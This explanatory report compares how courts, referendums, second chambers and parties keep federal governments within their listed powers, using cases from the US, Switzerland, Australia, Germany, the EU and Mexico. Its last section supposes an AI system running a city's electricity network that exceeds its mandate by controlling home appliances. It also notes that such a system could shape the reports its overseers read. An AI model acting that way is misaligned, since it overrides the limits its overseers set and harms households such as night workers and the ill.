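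The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. According to Legal 500's *Supreme Court To Review Constitutionality Of Federal Home-Distilling Ban* (2026), the Court chose this case because McNutt had a clearer right to sue, having already received a warning letter from federal officials. The article predicts argument early in 2027 and a decision by early July.

Other disputes are pending in the lower courts or in petitions to the Supreme Court. Reason's *Commerce Clause Archives* lists an August 2026 ruling in which a federal judge rejected rules on gun silencers and short-barrelled rifles. Congress had justified the rules as part of a tax and then abolished the tax. In another case, a woman convicted of kidnapping has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Congress can reach a crime just because the criminal used a car, even one that never left the state.

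HeraldNet's opinion article *The impact of three U.S. Supreme Court rulings on free enterprise* (2026) describes the U.S. Supreme Court justices as reluctant to hold that Congress has exceeded its powers. It notes that they decided the year's best-known case on national power, about President Trump's tariffs, by interpreting a statute.

A victory for McNutt might not last either. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, welcomes the ruling but points out that the judges did not consider the Commerce Clause. Home-made whisky, much like Filburn's wheat and the marijuana in *Raich*, replaces something people would otherwise buy in a national market. The Cato Institute urged the Court to take Ream's case and overrule *Raich*. If the justices rule only on the power to tax, the government could still defend the ban under the Commerce Clause, and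 the distillers might need a second lawsuit.

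## When can limits hold without a judge, and what does a judge add?

The justices who hear McNutt's case on home distilling have no army or police to make the President and Congress obey them, but officials usually obey the Court anyway. Political scientists and economists explain this with the idea of a self-enforcing limit, which those in power have an interest in obeying because of how others will respond if they don't.

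*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem. Citizens can stop officials who overstep, but only if enough of them act together, which is hard to arrange when a violation hurts some of them and not others.

### Promises with no outside enforcer

If a firm breaks a contract, the other side can sue and the government will enforce the judgment. Leeson and Suarez (2016) point out in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* that no such outside enforcer exists when the government breaks a promise to limit its own power. Traders without courts often enforce their agreements by refusing to deal again with anyone who cheats them. Most citizens cannot do this to their government because emigrating is too hard. Their main remaining threat is to rebel together, and each group will hold back unless it expects enough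 others to join.

States in a federation have milder means of resistance, such as the refusals to cooperate that Madison described, but they face the same difficulty. When Kentucky and Virginia protested in 1798, no other state joined them.

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 2005) models how states can keep a federation's centre within its limits. The centre needs enough power to provide common goods and to punish states that don't contribute their share, but it can use the same power to take over the states' work. In the model, a constitution can help the states police the centre by giving them a shared idea of what counts as a violation. Each state can then follow a trigger strategy, cooperating while the centre keeps to its limits and withdrawing cooperation once it breaks them.

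A 1997 draft with the same title also found that the more states would lose by leaving the federation, the more the centre can extract from them, and that the centre will treat some states worse than others. Unequal treatment matters because a state the centre has left alone has little reason to resist.

### An example with two states

In an example with invented numbers, a federation has two states, East and West. Losing a power to the centre leaves a state 3 units worse off. Resisting leaves it 1 unit worse off and succeeds only if both states resist.

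| | Losses if the centre targets both states | Losses if the centre targets only East |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | East 1, West 1 | East 1, West 1 |
| Only East resists | East 4, West 3 | East 4, West 0 |
| Only West resists | East 3, West 4 | East 3, West 1 |
| Neither resists | East 3, West 3 | East 3, West 0 |

When the centre targets both states, each does best to copy the other. East loses 3 if it gives way, whatever West does. If East resists, it loses 1 if West also resists and 4 if West gives way. So the states may both resist or both give way, depending on what each expects the other to do. If East puts the chance that West will resist at *p*, its expected loss from resisting is 1 + 3(1 − *p*), which is less than 3 only when *p* is above one-third.

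When the centre targets only East, West loses 1 by helping and nothing by staying out, so it stays out whatever East does. East expects this and gives way. The centre therefore gets what it wants even if both states fully agree that it has broken the constitution.

West might act differently if it looked beyond a single round. Suppose that a centre that succeeds against East will turn on West next with probability *q*, while a centre that fails will leave both alone. If West stays out, its expected future loss is 3*q*. West will help if that is more than the 1 it loses by helping, which means *q* must be above one-third. This assumes West is sure that East will resist. If West thinks East is only as likely as not to resist, its help works only half the time, and *q* must be above two-thirds. For a state government that cares little about losses after the next election, *q* would have to be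 higher still.

Having more states also creates a free-rider problem. If a federation has fifty states and thirty are enough to defeat the centre, each would rather be among the twenty that contribute nothing. In a draft paper, De Figueiredo and Weingast similarly found that voluntary cooperation on joint projects such as defence became harder to sustain as the number of states grew.

### What a ruling changes

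Now suppose the centre passes a law that affects both states, and it is unclear whether the constitution allows it. East's lawyers think it doesn't, but East sees only a 25 per cent chance that West agrees and will resist. East therefore expects to lose 3.25 by resisting and 3 by giving way, so it gives way. West reasons the same way, and both states give way to a law that both think invalid.

A court then rules publicly that the law is invalid. It cannot punish anyone, and the costs and losses in the table stay the same. But East now knows that West has heard the ruling, and that West knows East has heard it. If East's estimate rises to 80 per cent, its expected loss from resisting falls to 1.6, and it resists. Confidential legal advice to each state would not have had this effect, because East would have learned nothing about West. A centre that foresees this may not pass the law, so a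 court that rarely strikes anything down may still be effective.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally that a legal order does not require a central authority that can use force. Ordinary people can punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or damaging their reputation, as long as some institution defines which acts deserve punishment. That institution's rules must be clear, stable and open to everyone.

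A ruler may even want a body that could organise resistance. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader who can safely break promises to supporters will struggle to recruit them. The leader can gain more support by organising supporters into a court (a gathering of followers, not a panel of judges) that could bring him down.

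Ambiguity is one way a public ruling can fail. Even if East's lawyers are certain that the judgment condemns the law, East will still give way if it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that West's lawyers will read it the same way. This may be another reason the anti-commandeering rule, which draws a clearer line, has worked better than the limits on the commerce power.

A ruling also does little to help a state that the centre has singled out. West stayed out because of what it would lose by helping East, and a judgment in East's favour does not reduce that loss. The judgment can help only if West concludes from its reasoning that the centre could do the same to West, which raises *q*.

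West has less reason to resist if it gains from the violation, as states that already had a drinking age of 21 may have gained when Congress pressed the others to raise theirs. If West gains 1 from the rule imposed on East, it will resist only to avoid an expected future loss above 2. If it gains 2, that loss would have to be above 3, which is more than West can ever lose, so no ruling, however clear, will make it resist.

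Finally, the centre may break a limit even when rebellion is likely. Leeson and Suarez note that a ruler may do this if the limit takes away so much that power is hardly worth keeping on those terms.

Leeson and Suarez give three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. Its limits must be public and reasonably clear, the ruler and the citizens who agree to it must both gain from it, and it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. King John disregarded the Magna Carta of 1215 within 90 days, and civil war followed. The charter reissued in 1225 lasted, and Leeson and Suarez argue that only this version met all three conditions. They also discuss a charter protecting England's Jews, which John confirmed in 1201. Other groups had no stake in it, and Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290.

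These cases fit the theory but test it only weakly. John died in 1216, and nobles, clergy and courtiers largely governed England while his son Henry III was a boy. Historians often credit the charter's survival to that experience of government by council. Two charters are too few to show whether that explanation or the theory is better.

### Da Silva's case for a third party

The coordination model shows that a court can be useful. Da Silva makes the stronger claim that any federation needs an impartial third party, and that the third party should normally be a court. Da Silva argues roughly as follows:

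1. In a federation, national and regional governments each have the final say over some subjects, under a constitution that neither may override.
2. They will disagree about where those subjects end, because a list of powers allows more than one reading.
3. No government should set the terms of its own authority, and political bargaining favours the stronger side over the one with the better claim. Conflict resolution therefore requires a third party.
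4. Governments also have reasons to leave their assigned powers when nobody objects, and the two levels may agree to do so. Border policing therefore requires a third party as well.
5. The third party must not make laws or answer to those who do, and it needs some motive to protect the division of powers.
6. Independent courts fit this description better than any existing alternative.

The third premise is about fairness, and it holds even if both governments are honest and well informed. The fourth depends on how governments behave. Da Silva suggests that governments want to pass popular laws, even on subjects outside their powers, and to leave unpopular decisions to other governments. He says some national governments arguably read their own public health powers narrowly during the COVID-19 pandemic to avoid making unpopular decisions. He adds that a government has little reason to accept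 limits on itself unless it expects the others to keep to theirs.

In Weingast's model, governments police one another only when enough of them lose by a violation, so the model doesn't contradict the fourth premise. When both levels welcome the violation, as in Mexico under one-party rule, nobody is waiting for a court's signal to resist. To police the border, a court must therefore do more than coordinate resistance. Its ruling must have some effect of its own, for instance because judges refuse to convict people under the invalid law.

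Da Silva bases the sixth premise partly on judges' habits and training. Judges are used to working from a text and from earlier decisions, which restrains them and lets others check their reasoning. He also finds the alternatives disappointing. Ethiopia lets the second chamber of its parliament interpret the constitution, but the chamber has 118 members, many without legal training, and holds only two regular meetings a year. An advisory council that includes Supreme Court judges does most of the interpreting. He concedes that a better institution could turn up, so he treats his conclusion as a presumption in favour of courts.

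The sixth premise also faces a democratic objection from the law professor Adrienne Stone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues against letting courts strike down laws that violate rights, and Stone thinks anyone who accepts his argument should extend it to the division of powers. She argues that deciding which government should control a subject also involves moral concepts, that the constitution's words do not settle the matter, and that judges have no special insight into it. Most judges are also not accountable to voters, so their answer has less legitimacy than a legislature's. Stone would still accept some forms of judicial review that leave the legislature a chance to respond.

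Da Silva answers that judges know which interpretations a community has already accepted as authoritative, and that governments need a stable reading of their powers to plan. He says his argument does not depend on judges having better moral insight. Stone finds the point about stability persuasive, though she thinks it applies to rights as well. She also grants that a third party may be necessary to resolve conflicts, but Da Silva notes that she does not discuss border policing. He admits that his case may not fully answer her objection.

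Da Silva's answer seems good for conflict resolution. If an elected national legislature and an elected regional one both claim a subject, the advice to defer to elected representatives doesn't settle which one should prevail. His answer is less convincing for border policing. When the two legislatures agree on a national firearms registry, a court that stops them overrules both. Da Silva can repeat his complaint that such agreements bypass the amendment procedure. But that procedure usually requires far more than an ordinary majority, and Stone could fairly ask why judges should decide when it applies.

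The coordination model offers some support for her compromise. If a legislature could override a ruling only by an open vote, every state would still know what the court thought and that the legislature had gone ahead regardless.

### Combining imperfect safeguards

The political scientist Jenna Bednar thinks a federation can use both courts and politics to keep powers limited. Her book *The Robust Federation* (2008) argues that no safeguard is sufficient alone, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses while still letting the boundaries adjust.

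In the chapter *Redundancy*, Bednar describes each safeguard by a signal and a threshold. The signal is the safeguard's imperfect information about what a government has done. The threshold is how bad that has to look before a penalty follows. Safeguards also differ in the penalty. Applied to the United States, her approach gives roughly this picture:

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Penalty | When it fails |
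|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by states | A serious intrusion on many states | Refusal to cooperate | The violation is small |
| Structural: separate branches and chambers | A bill that one of them opposes | Delay or defeat | One party controls them all |
| Political: parties | A policy that hurts state party officials | Less help at elections | The party badly wants the policy |
| Popular: voters | An unpopular policy that voters notice | Loss of office | The policy is popular or hard to follow |
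| Judicial: courts | A lawsuit | An invalid law | Nobody can sue, or the public overwhelmingly supports the law |

Retaliation is the natural penalty between governments, but the chapter *The Safeguards of Federalism* explains that it is too damaging to deter everyday violations. A state will not stop running a welfare programme over one intrusive paragraph in a federal statute. A court can strike out the paragraph, which is a more believable response to a minor violation because the penalty is much lighter.

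Another reason voters are a weak safeguard is that a federation gives them no way to express a view about how the whole system should divide its work, as Bednar (2002) observes in *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government*. They can reward or punish a member of Congress, but the vote also covers everything else the member did. She argues in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* that the political process deters encroachment under average conditions but fails under more extreme ones, because politicians choose policies according to the risk to their own re-election.

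Courts are weakest when one group controls the whole national government, which is when the states most need their protection. Bednar (2001), in *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent*, argues that judges can best resist the national government when rival parties or branches share power, because a divided government finds it harder to retaliate.

Bednar's suggested remedy is precedent, which she thinks strengthens judges as well as restricting them. A court that threatens to strike down a law may back down, and politicians know this. If earlier cases seem to compel the result, the threat is more credible, and the public's respect for precedent protects the judges afterwards. That protection disappears when the public overwhelmingly wants the law. She therefore expects courts to establish precedents in favourable periods and rely on them in worse ones.

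The American record since then gives this limited support. *Lopez* and *Morrison* came when Democrats held the presidency and Republicans held Congress. In 2005 Republicans held both, and the Court upheld the marijuana ban in *Raich* despite those two precedents. *Raich* fits her worry about united governments better than it fits her remedy, but it is only one case, and the justices who changed sides had legal reasons for treating it differently.

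A new safeguard helps most when it works where the others fail. The chapter *Coverage* makes this a requirement of good design, because governments can exploit a federation in several ways and each needs a safeguard. A second chamber controlled by the same party as the first adds little, while a court where private citizens can bring cases adds more because it may act on a violation that suits every party.

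But safeguards also mistakenly punish governments for lawful acts. Suppose the centre takes 100 actions in a year, 10 of them violations. A safeguard that stops 60 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of lawful acts would stop 6 violations and 9 lawful acts. If we add a second safeguard with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and let either one block an act, the two together would stop about 8 violations and 17 lawful acts on average. That is roughly two more violations and eight more lawful acts than the first safeguard would stop alone.

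That might be worthwhile if each violation did great harm and the blocked acts were minor. Otherwise the federation would be better off without the second safeguard, or with a rule that both must object. Under that rule they would block only about 1 lawful act but stop fewer than 4 violations. Bednar warns that penalties that come too often build frustration and make leaving the union look attractive. The right threshold can also change, so a safeguard that once worked well may later punish too much or too little.

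### Waiting for complaints

A safeguard needs a way to detect violations. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can learn what executive agencies are doing. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects samples of their work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what agencies do and to complain, and it steps in when it receives complaints.

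McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers responding to complaints, which they call "fire-alarm" oversight, to carrying out routine inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on lawful conduct and still miss violations outside their sample. Complaints point to harm that somebody cares about, and members of Congress can earn gratitude by putting it right. Scholars had taken the shortage of visible inspections as a sign of neglect, but on this account Congress may be relying on complaints instead.

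Later work qualifies both halves of the argument. Hall and Miler (2008) note that an alarm sometimes achieves nothing unless individual legislators decide to intervene, and that scholars knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures for complaining. Selin (*Keeping tabs on the executive*, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier studies had recognised.

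American federal courts depend entirely on alarms, because they can rule only when somebody sues. This works well for conflict resolution, where there is always a complainant, but much less well for border policing. Suppose that of the 10 violations in the last example, 6 hurt someone who is willing to complain and 4 suit everyone involved. Alarms could expose the 6 but never the other 4. Inspectors who checked 20 of the 100 acts at random would find only 2 violations on average, but each violation of either kind would have the same 20% chance of being found.

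Inspectors could improve on this by focusing on agreements between the two levels of government, since neither side is likely to report those. The inspectors would have to be independent of both, or they would have the same reasons not to report them.

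## What do Switzerland, Germany, the European Union and other systems show?

The United States has had both a Senate and a Supreme Court throughout its history, so its record cannot show how well either would limit federal power alone. Other systems combine courts and politics differently, and Switzerland comes closest to relying on politics alone.

### Switzerland's referendums

The Swiss constitution lists the national government's powers and leaves the rest to the 26 cantons. Article 190 requires every court to apply federal statutes (droit-bilingue.ch, *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation*, 1999). Judges may say that a federal statute exceeds the national government's powers, but they must still apply it. They can strike down a cantonal law that exceeds the canton's powers, so they enforce the division of powers only against the cantons.

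Switzerland leaves it to voters to limit the national government's powers. *Courts in Federal Countries* (Aroney and Kincaid 2017), a collection on thirteen countries, describes two kinds of referendum. To gain a new power, the national government needs a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of voters nationally and in most cantons. An ordinary statute goes to a vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons demand one, and then it needs only a national majority.

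Power in Switzerland has still centralised. Dardanelli and Mueller's *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848–2010* scores the cantons' control of 22 policy areas every ten years, from 7 (the cantons decide everything) to 1 (the national government does). The average score for making law fell from 5.91 in 1850 to 2.91 in 2010. All 81 changes recorded in these areas moved power to the centre. The cantons kept more of the work of carrying out policy, where the average fell from 6.38 to 4.73.

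Swiss voters rejected some centralising proposals in referendums but approved most of the major ones at the first attempt. Dardanelli and Mueller think the causes of centralisation were mainly social, as people moved between cantons more often, came to identify with the country as a whole and expected similar public services everywhere. The referendums slowed centralisation and probably made it less thorough.

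The list grew because voters and cantons lengthened it through amendments that the constitution allows, so its growth is not a failure to enforce it. They amended the 1874 constitution 155 times before replacing it in 1999. American courts, by contrast, let Congress regulate home-grown wheat without any amendment. Dardanelli and Mueller suggest that the lack of judicial review may help explain why the Swiss amend so often, since judges elsewhere can adjust a constitution by reinterpreting it.

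The Swiss system is weakest when a federal statute exceeds the list of powers without an amendment. The cantons can force a vote on the statute, but voters may consider only whether they like it. The cantons have used this power only twice. In 2004, voters rejected a package of tax cuts that would have reduced the cantons' revenue. In March 2026, they voted on a law that taxes husbands and wives separately. Bär & Karrer's *Individual Taxation Approved in Referendum* (2026) notes that citizens had also called for this vote. Ten cantons opposed the law, and the wealth magazine Spear's reports that they complained about its effect on single-earner households and the 1.7 million extra tax returns a year. The law passed with 54.26 per cent of the vote, although more than two-thirds of voters in Appenzell Innerrhoden said no, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee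 and back individual taxation* (2026).

Those complaints were about the law's merits, so the two votes are weak evidence of how voters would treat a popular law that was plainly outside the list. No one keeps an official count of laws outside the list, because no court can declare one invalid.

### Australia's Work Choices case

Australian governments also tried to expand the national parliament's listed powers by referendum. The constitution gave parliament power over labour relations only through conciliation and arbitration of disputes that crossed state borders. Several times in the twentieth century, governments asked voters for wider powers over employment or companies, and voters refused.

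In 2005 John Howard's government replaced much of the states' employment law with its Work Choices law, which rested mainly on a different entry in the list, the power to make laws about trading, financial and foreign corporations. Every state has the same number of senators, but the senators voted along party lines and Howard's coalition had a majority. All six states had Labor governments. Five sued, as did trade unions, and Tasmania intervened in the case.

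The High Court upheld the law in 2006 by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that a law about how a corporation treats its employees is a law about corporations. It did not accept that the narrower labour power limited the corporations power, or that judges should read the list to preserve a balance between the nation and the states. The failed referendums did not change the result, so the judges gave the national government roughly the power that voters had declined to give it.

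Howard lost the 2007 election, partly because Work Choices was unpopular, but the federal government kept the power the Court had upheld. The new Labor government based its replacement law on the same corporations power, and every state except Western Australia then handed the federal government most of its remaining control over private employment.

Control over Swiss employment law also moved to the centre, from a score of 7 to 3. The result was much the same in both countries, though the Swiss had to amend their constitution to achieve it. That requirement matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the people should decide when the list of enumerated powers grows, but not much to those concerned only with how much power the states keep.

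### Germany's Bundesrat and its court

German state governments have a much stronger position in national politics than American ones. Their ministers represent them in the Bundesrat, the second chamber, where each state has three to six votes and must cast them as a block. This gives them more control than American states had over the original Senate, where a state government could not recall a senator who ignored it.

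The Bundesrat can veto bills that affect the states in certain ways, for example by imposing costs or telling them how to administer a law. Such bills made up more than half of federal legislation before a 2006 reform and roughly four in ten since. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, can override the Bundesrat's objections to the rest.

Germany's state governments sit in the Bundesrat, which gives them a reason to defend their own influence, but not necessarily the limits on national power. For decades they agreed to let the national government take over subjects, and gained a say in how it legislated on them. The state parliaments, which have no seats in the Bundesrat, lost control of those subjects. Kramer might regard this as federalism working well, but it did not preserve the original list of national powers.

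Germany's Federal Constitutional Court at first did little to limit national power. On many shared subjects, the constitution allowed national legislation only where there was a need for it, but the Court left that judgment largely to the national parliament. In 1994 the states helped pass an amendment that tightened the test and let the Bundesrat, state governments and state parliaments ask the Court to enforce it. The Court began enforcing the test in earnest in 2002.

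In 2015, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a federal law that paid parents €150 a month if they did not use publicly funded childcare for their small children. Hamburg's government had lacked the votes to stop the benefit in Berlin and challenged it in court. The judges held unanimously that the country did not need a national law on the subject. States that wanted the benefit could still pay it themselves, and Bavaria introduced its own.

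The way the Court's members are chosen may partly explain its independence. The Bundestag elects half of them and the Bundesrat the other half, for a single term of twelve years. Each election requires a two-thirds majority, so one party usually cannot fill a seat alone. Germany fits Bednar's advice to combine safeguards that fail in different circumstances, and here the political safeguard also repaired the judicial one. But the states lost some of what they had won when the 2006 reform exempted many subjects from the tightened test.

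### Objections to European laws

The European Union (EU) also has only the powers its member states have granted it by treaty. Both judicial and political safeguards apply to its laws, so one can compare the two kinds of safeguard directly.

Since 2009 national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to a proposal from the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws. Each country's parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if there are two. With 27 members there are 54 votes, and the effects depend on how many of them object:

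- **One-third, or 18 votes.** The Commission must review the proposal, but may keep it if it gives reasons. For proposals on police and criminal justice, one-quarter is enough. This is known as a yellow card.
- **A majority, or 28 votes.** If the Commission keeps a proposal under the ordinary legislative procedure, either a majority in the European Parliament or 55 per cent of the governments in the Council can stop it. This is an orange card.

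Between 2009 and 2024, parliaments reached the first threshold three times and never reached the second. In 2012 they objected to a proposed regulation on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of political support and denying that the parliaments were right. In 2013 they objected to a proposal for a European public prosecutor, which the Commission kept, and a group of states eventually set up the office without the others. In 2016, parliaments mostly from central and eastern Europe objected to proposed rules on the pay of workers sent abroad. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

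The procedure lets parliaments object on grounds of subsidiarity, meaning that the member states could handle a matter well enough themselves. Strictly speaking, parliaments cannot use the procedure to argue that the EU has no power over the subject at all. The place to make that argument is the Court of Justice, where any member state can bring a case alone.

Germany sued after other governments outvoted it on a 1998 directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The treaties did not let the EU harmonise national health laws, so lawmakers had relied on their power to improve the internal market. In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. It held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market, and that a measure must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. The Court found that banning tobacco advertising on posters, ashtrays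 and parasols did neither.

The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, covering advertising in newspapers, on radio and online. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. Lawmakers had learned to explain which obstacles a measure would remove, much as Congress learned to add a clause about interstate commerce to its ban on guns near schools. The Court has rarely annulled legislation since then on the ground that the EU lacked the power to pass it.

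Opponents of the EU's 2022 directive on minimum wages tried both safeguards. The treaties exclude pay from the EU's powers over working conditions. The parliaments of Denmark, Sweden and Malta objected to the proposal but had only 6 of the 18 votes they needed. Denmark then sued, with Sweden's support. Seven states, including Germany, France and Spain, defended the directive, as EUR-Lex's *Case C-19/23* (2026) records.

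An Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended annulling the entire Minimum Wage Directive, according to Kliemt's *European Court of Justice partially annuls the Minimum Wage Directive* (2025). The judges annulled two provisions, one listing criteria that states with a legal minimum wage had to use in setting it and the other preventing automatic indexation from lowering it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) explains that the treaties exclude only "direct interference" in pay from the EU's powers. The judges thought a wider exclusion would have left the EU with little real power over working conditions. They ordered Denmark, which had mostly lost, to pay two-thirds of its opponents' costs.

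Neither the Court nor the parliamentary yellow-card procedure has stopped many EU laws. The Court did more for Denmark, mainly because one determined government could use it without finding allies. Counting yellow cards may understate political restraint, because governments can also block bills while negotiating in the Council. In this case, though, Denmark and Sweden voted against the directive in the Council and were outvoted.

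### The German court and the European Central Bank

The Court of Justice is an EU institution, so it faces the same suspicion as the US Supreme Court, even though national governments choose its judges. Germany's Constitutional Court has long claimed the power to check whether EU bodies have exceeded the powers Germany granted them. In May 2020 it found for the first time that they had.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of public debt to raise inflation. Groups of German citizens complained that it had moved from monetary policy, which the treaties assign to the EU, into economic policy, which largely remains with member states. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the Court of Justice's review had been too lenient to bind them. They also held that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing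 to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. Unless the ECB showed this within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

The bank's council discussed the side effects and released documents to the German authorities. The German government and the Bundestag said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Constitutional Court refused a request for further enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June for defying EU law, but dropped them in December after Germany formally affirmed the authority of the Court of Justice.

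The ruling led the bank to explain itself but did not reduce its powers. It may still have made EU institutions more careful, though that is hard to measure. The ruling also revived Kentucky's remedy of 1798 by having a member's own court judge the limits of the union's powers. If all 27 countries did this, the EU's powers could differ from country to country. In October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose independence was in dispute, rejected parts of the EU treaties.

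### Party control in Mexico

Mexico shows that a list of enumerated powers can fail to limit the central government when politics settles every dispute and nobody in politics needs the list. The Partido Revolucionario Institucional and its predecessors held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Da Silva contrasts the party's internal dealings with constitutional enforcement. In practice, the president chose the party's candidates for governor, and because governors could serve only one term, their next job also depended on him. Under Carlos Salinas, president from 1988 to 1994, governors in about half the states left office early, some because he forced them out.

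A governor in that position had little reason to resist an intrusion. Kramer's account of American parties depends on national politicians needing something from state politicians, but in Mexico state politicians depended on national ones. For most of the period the party also controlled both Congress and the state legislatures, so it could amend the constitution almost at will, and written limits did little to restrain it.

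A reform in 1994 made it easier for states and municipalities to bring disputes to the Supreme Court. Three years later, the party lost its majority in the lower house, and the cases multiplied. Because the court's powers and political competition grew at around the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Centralizing and decentralizing trends on federal high courts*, a summary by Aroney and Kincaid, describes the court's later role as varied. The court gave state and local governments more room to use their powers, but presided over a judicial system that left state courts little authority of their own.

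The legal scholar James Gardner argued in 2026 that regional governments can resist an authoritarian centre only if courts uphold their powers. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?*, which summarises his article, adds that dependence on the centre's money also weakens regional governments. Mexico may soon provide another test. In 2025 its voters elected Supreme Court judges for the first time, under a reform by Morena, the new dominant party, and critics fear that the judges will be reluctant to oppose the party.

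### Do courts favour the centre?

An opponent of the US Constitution who wrote as "Brutus" predicted that the Supreme Court would "lean strongly in favor of the general government". Aroney and Kincaid think the record largely bears him out. Of the thirteen countries in their book, eleven let a high court review national laws. Nine of those courts have leaned mainly towards the centre:

| Tendency | Countries |
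|---|---|
| Clearly towards the centre | Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, United States |
| Towards the centre, but mixed | Canada, India, South Africa, Spain |
| Balanced | Belgium, Germany |
| Regularly towards the regions | None |

The book's foreword suggests as a reason that judges usually live in the national capital and mix with the national politicians who helped to appoint them. But it gives more weight to a country's politics than to its appointment rules. Canada's national government appoints its Supreme Court without having to consult the provinces, yet that court has respected the provinces more than the American court has respected the states.

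These findings count against the expectation that courts will keep national power small, but they are weaker evidence that courts *cause* centralisation. Switzerland centralised heavily while its judges had to apply every federal statute. Dardanelli and Mueller found that court rulings played no significant part in the main steps, and that most other long-established federations had centralised too. Their study is part of a project on six federations, whose overall conclusions appear in Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*. The Swiss scores measure which government controls a subject, so they do not show whether a different court would have slowed the change.

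A court's leaning is also hard to interpret because constitutions differ so much. India's national parliament can redraw state boundaries by a simple majority, so a judge who upholds such a law favours the centre but may only be following the text. To know who holds a government to its listed powers, we would need to know how often each court let the government exceed them, and lawyers disagree about that in every important case. The standard of comparison matters as well. The US Supreme Court has favoured the centre for most of the time since 1937, yet a World Bank index that Aroney and Kincaid cite still ranked the United States as the ninth most decentralised country in the world.

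Aroney and Kincaid asked experts to describe one country each and did not set out to test a theory. Thirteen countries would also be too few for a firm test, and only two of them, Switzerland and Ethiopia, deny their courts the power to strike down national laws. In Ethiopia, a single coalition of parties dominated, and few disputes over the division of powers were brought. The Swiss had centuries of practice in compromise before they founded their federation in 1848. That history may explain why they did without such a court and why their politicians usually ask before taking new powers. Another country that copied Article 190 therefore could not count on the same result.

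A change within one country is easier to interpret because much else stays the same. Germany kept its court and its party system when it tightened the test for national laws in 1994. Eight years later the court, which had long deferred to parliament, was enforcing the limit. New judges had joined by then, but the clearer test and the states' new right to sue over it probably made a difference.

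## Can an AI system's overseers be relied on to keep it within its mandate?

German states could hold the national government to its limits once they had a clear test and the right to sue. People harmed when an AI system exceeds its mandate often have neither, so they depend on its overseers, usually the company that built it and the organisation that uses it. Wechsler trusted Congress with the states' interests because its members answered to people who would suffer from an intrusion. Whether AI overseers deserve similar trust depends on who suffers when a system exceeds its mandate and what those people can do about it.

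### What the political argument needs

Supporters of political safeguards seldom set out all their assumptions in one place. The following list is this report's own analysis of what would have to be true for their argument to work for an AI mandate:

1. Somebody loses when the system exceeds its mandate. Nobody objects to an overstep that suits everyone involved, such as a national firearms registry that both levels of government want.
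2. The losers have a say in whether the system keeps its authority. State legislatures had such a say over senators until 1913.
3. The losers find out. A state can read a federal statute, but an AI system may leave no sign of what it did outside its own logs.
4. The benefits of the excess do not buy the losers off. New York's officials supported the radioactive waste law, which gave the state seven more years of access to other states' sites.
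5. The system cannot shape the losers' judgement. Mexican presidents could decide a governor's next job, so governors were hardly free to judge the centre's intrusions. An AI system may have a more direct route, because it can write the reports its overseers read.

An overseer may enforce a mandate for other reasons, such as conscience or fear of prosecution. But according to the political argument, self-interest will usually be enough, which is doubtful if any of the five fails.

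Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with government agencies, which know more about their subjects than the legislatures and courts that oversee them, and which may drift from their original purpose. American law partly makes up for these problems by requiring agencies to give their true reasons and to hear from the people a new rule would affect.

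Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, is more worried about people with no voice at all. She builds on the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who thought judges should generally trust legislatures but step in when politics fails to represent a minority. She argues that automated decisions can harm people who never realise it. A 27-year-old West Virginian with severe developmental disabilities did realise it when her Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A court sided with her because the contractor had neither disclosed the factors it used nor explained her result. But a cut that large is hard to miss, and she had a constitutional claim because the money came from a government programme. Someone who loses a little to a private company's system may not notice the loss and may have no constitutional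 claim.

### An AI system that runs a city's electricity

Suppose a city council runs the local electricity network and gives an AI system three tasks: forecasting demand, buying electricity and scheduling repairs. To protect equipment during repairs, the system can delay water heaters and reduce air conditioning in people's homes. It starts doing this every evening, when electricity is expensive, which lowers bills. Controlling appliances every evening is not one of its three tasks, but a lawyer could call it a way of buying electricity cheaply, much as the government's lawyers connected Filburn's home-grown wheat to the national market.

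Suppose the city has 50,000 households and each saves $6 a month, or $300,000 in all. Most hardly notice the change, but 2,000 households, including those of night workers and people whose illnesses make heat dangerous, would each pay $60 a month to avoid it.

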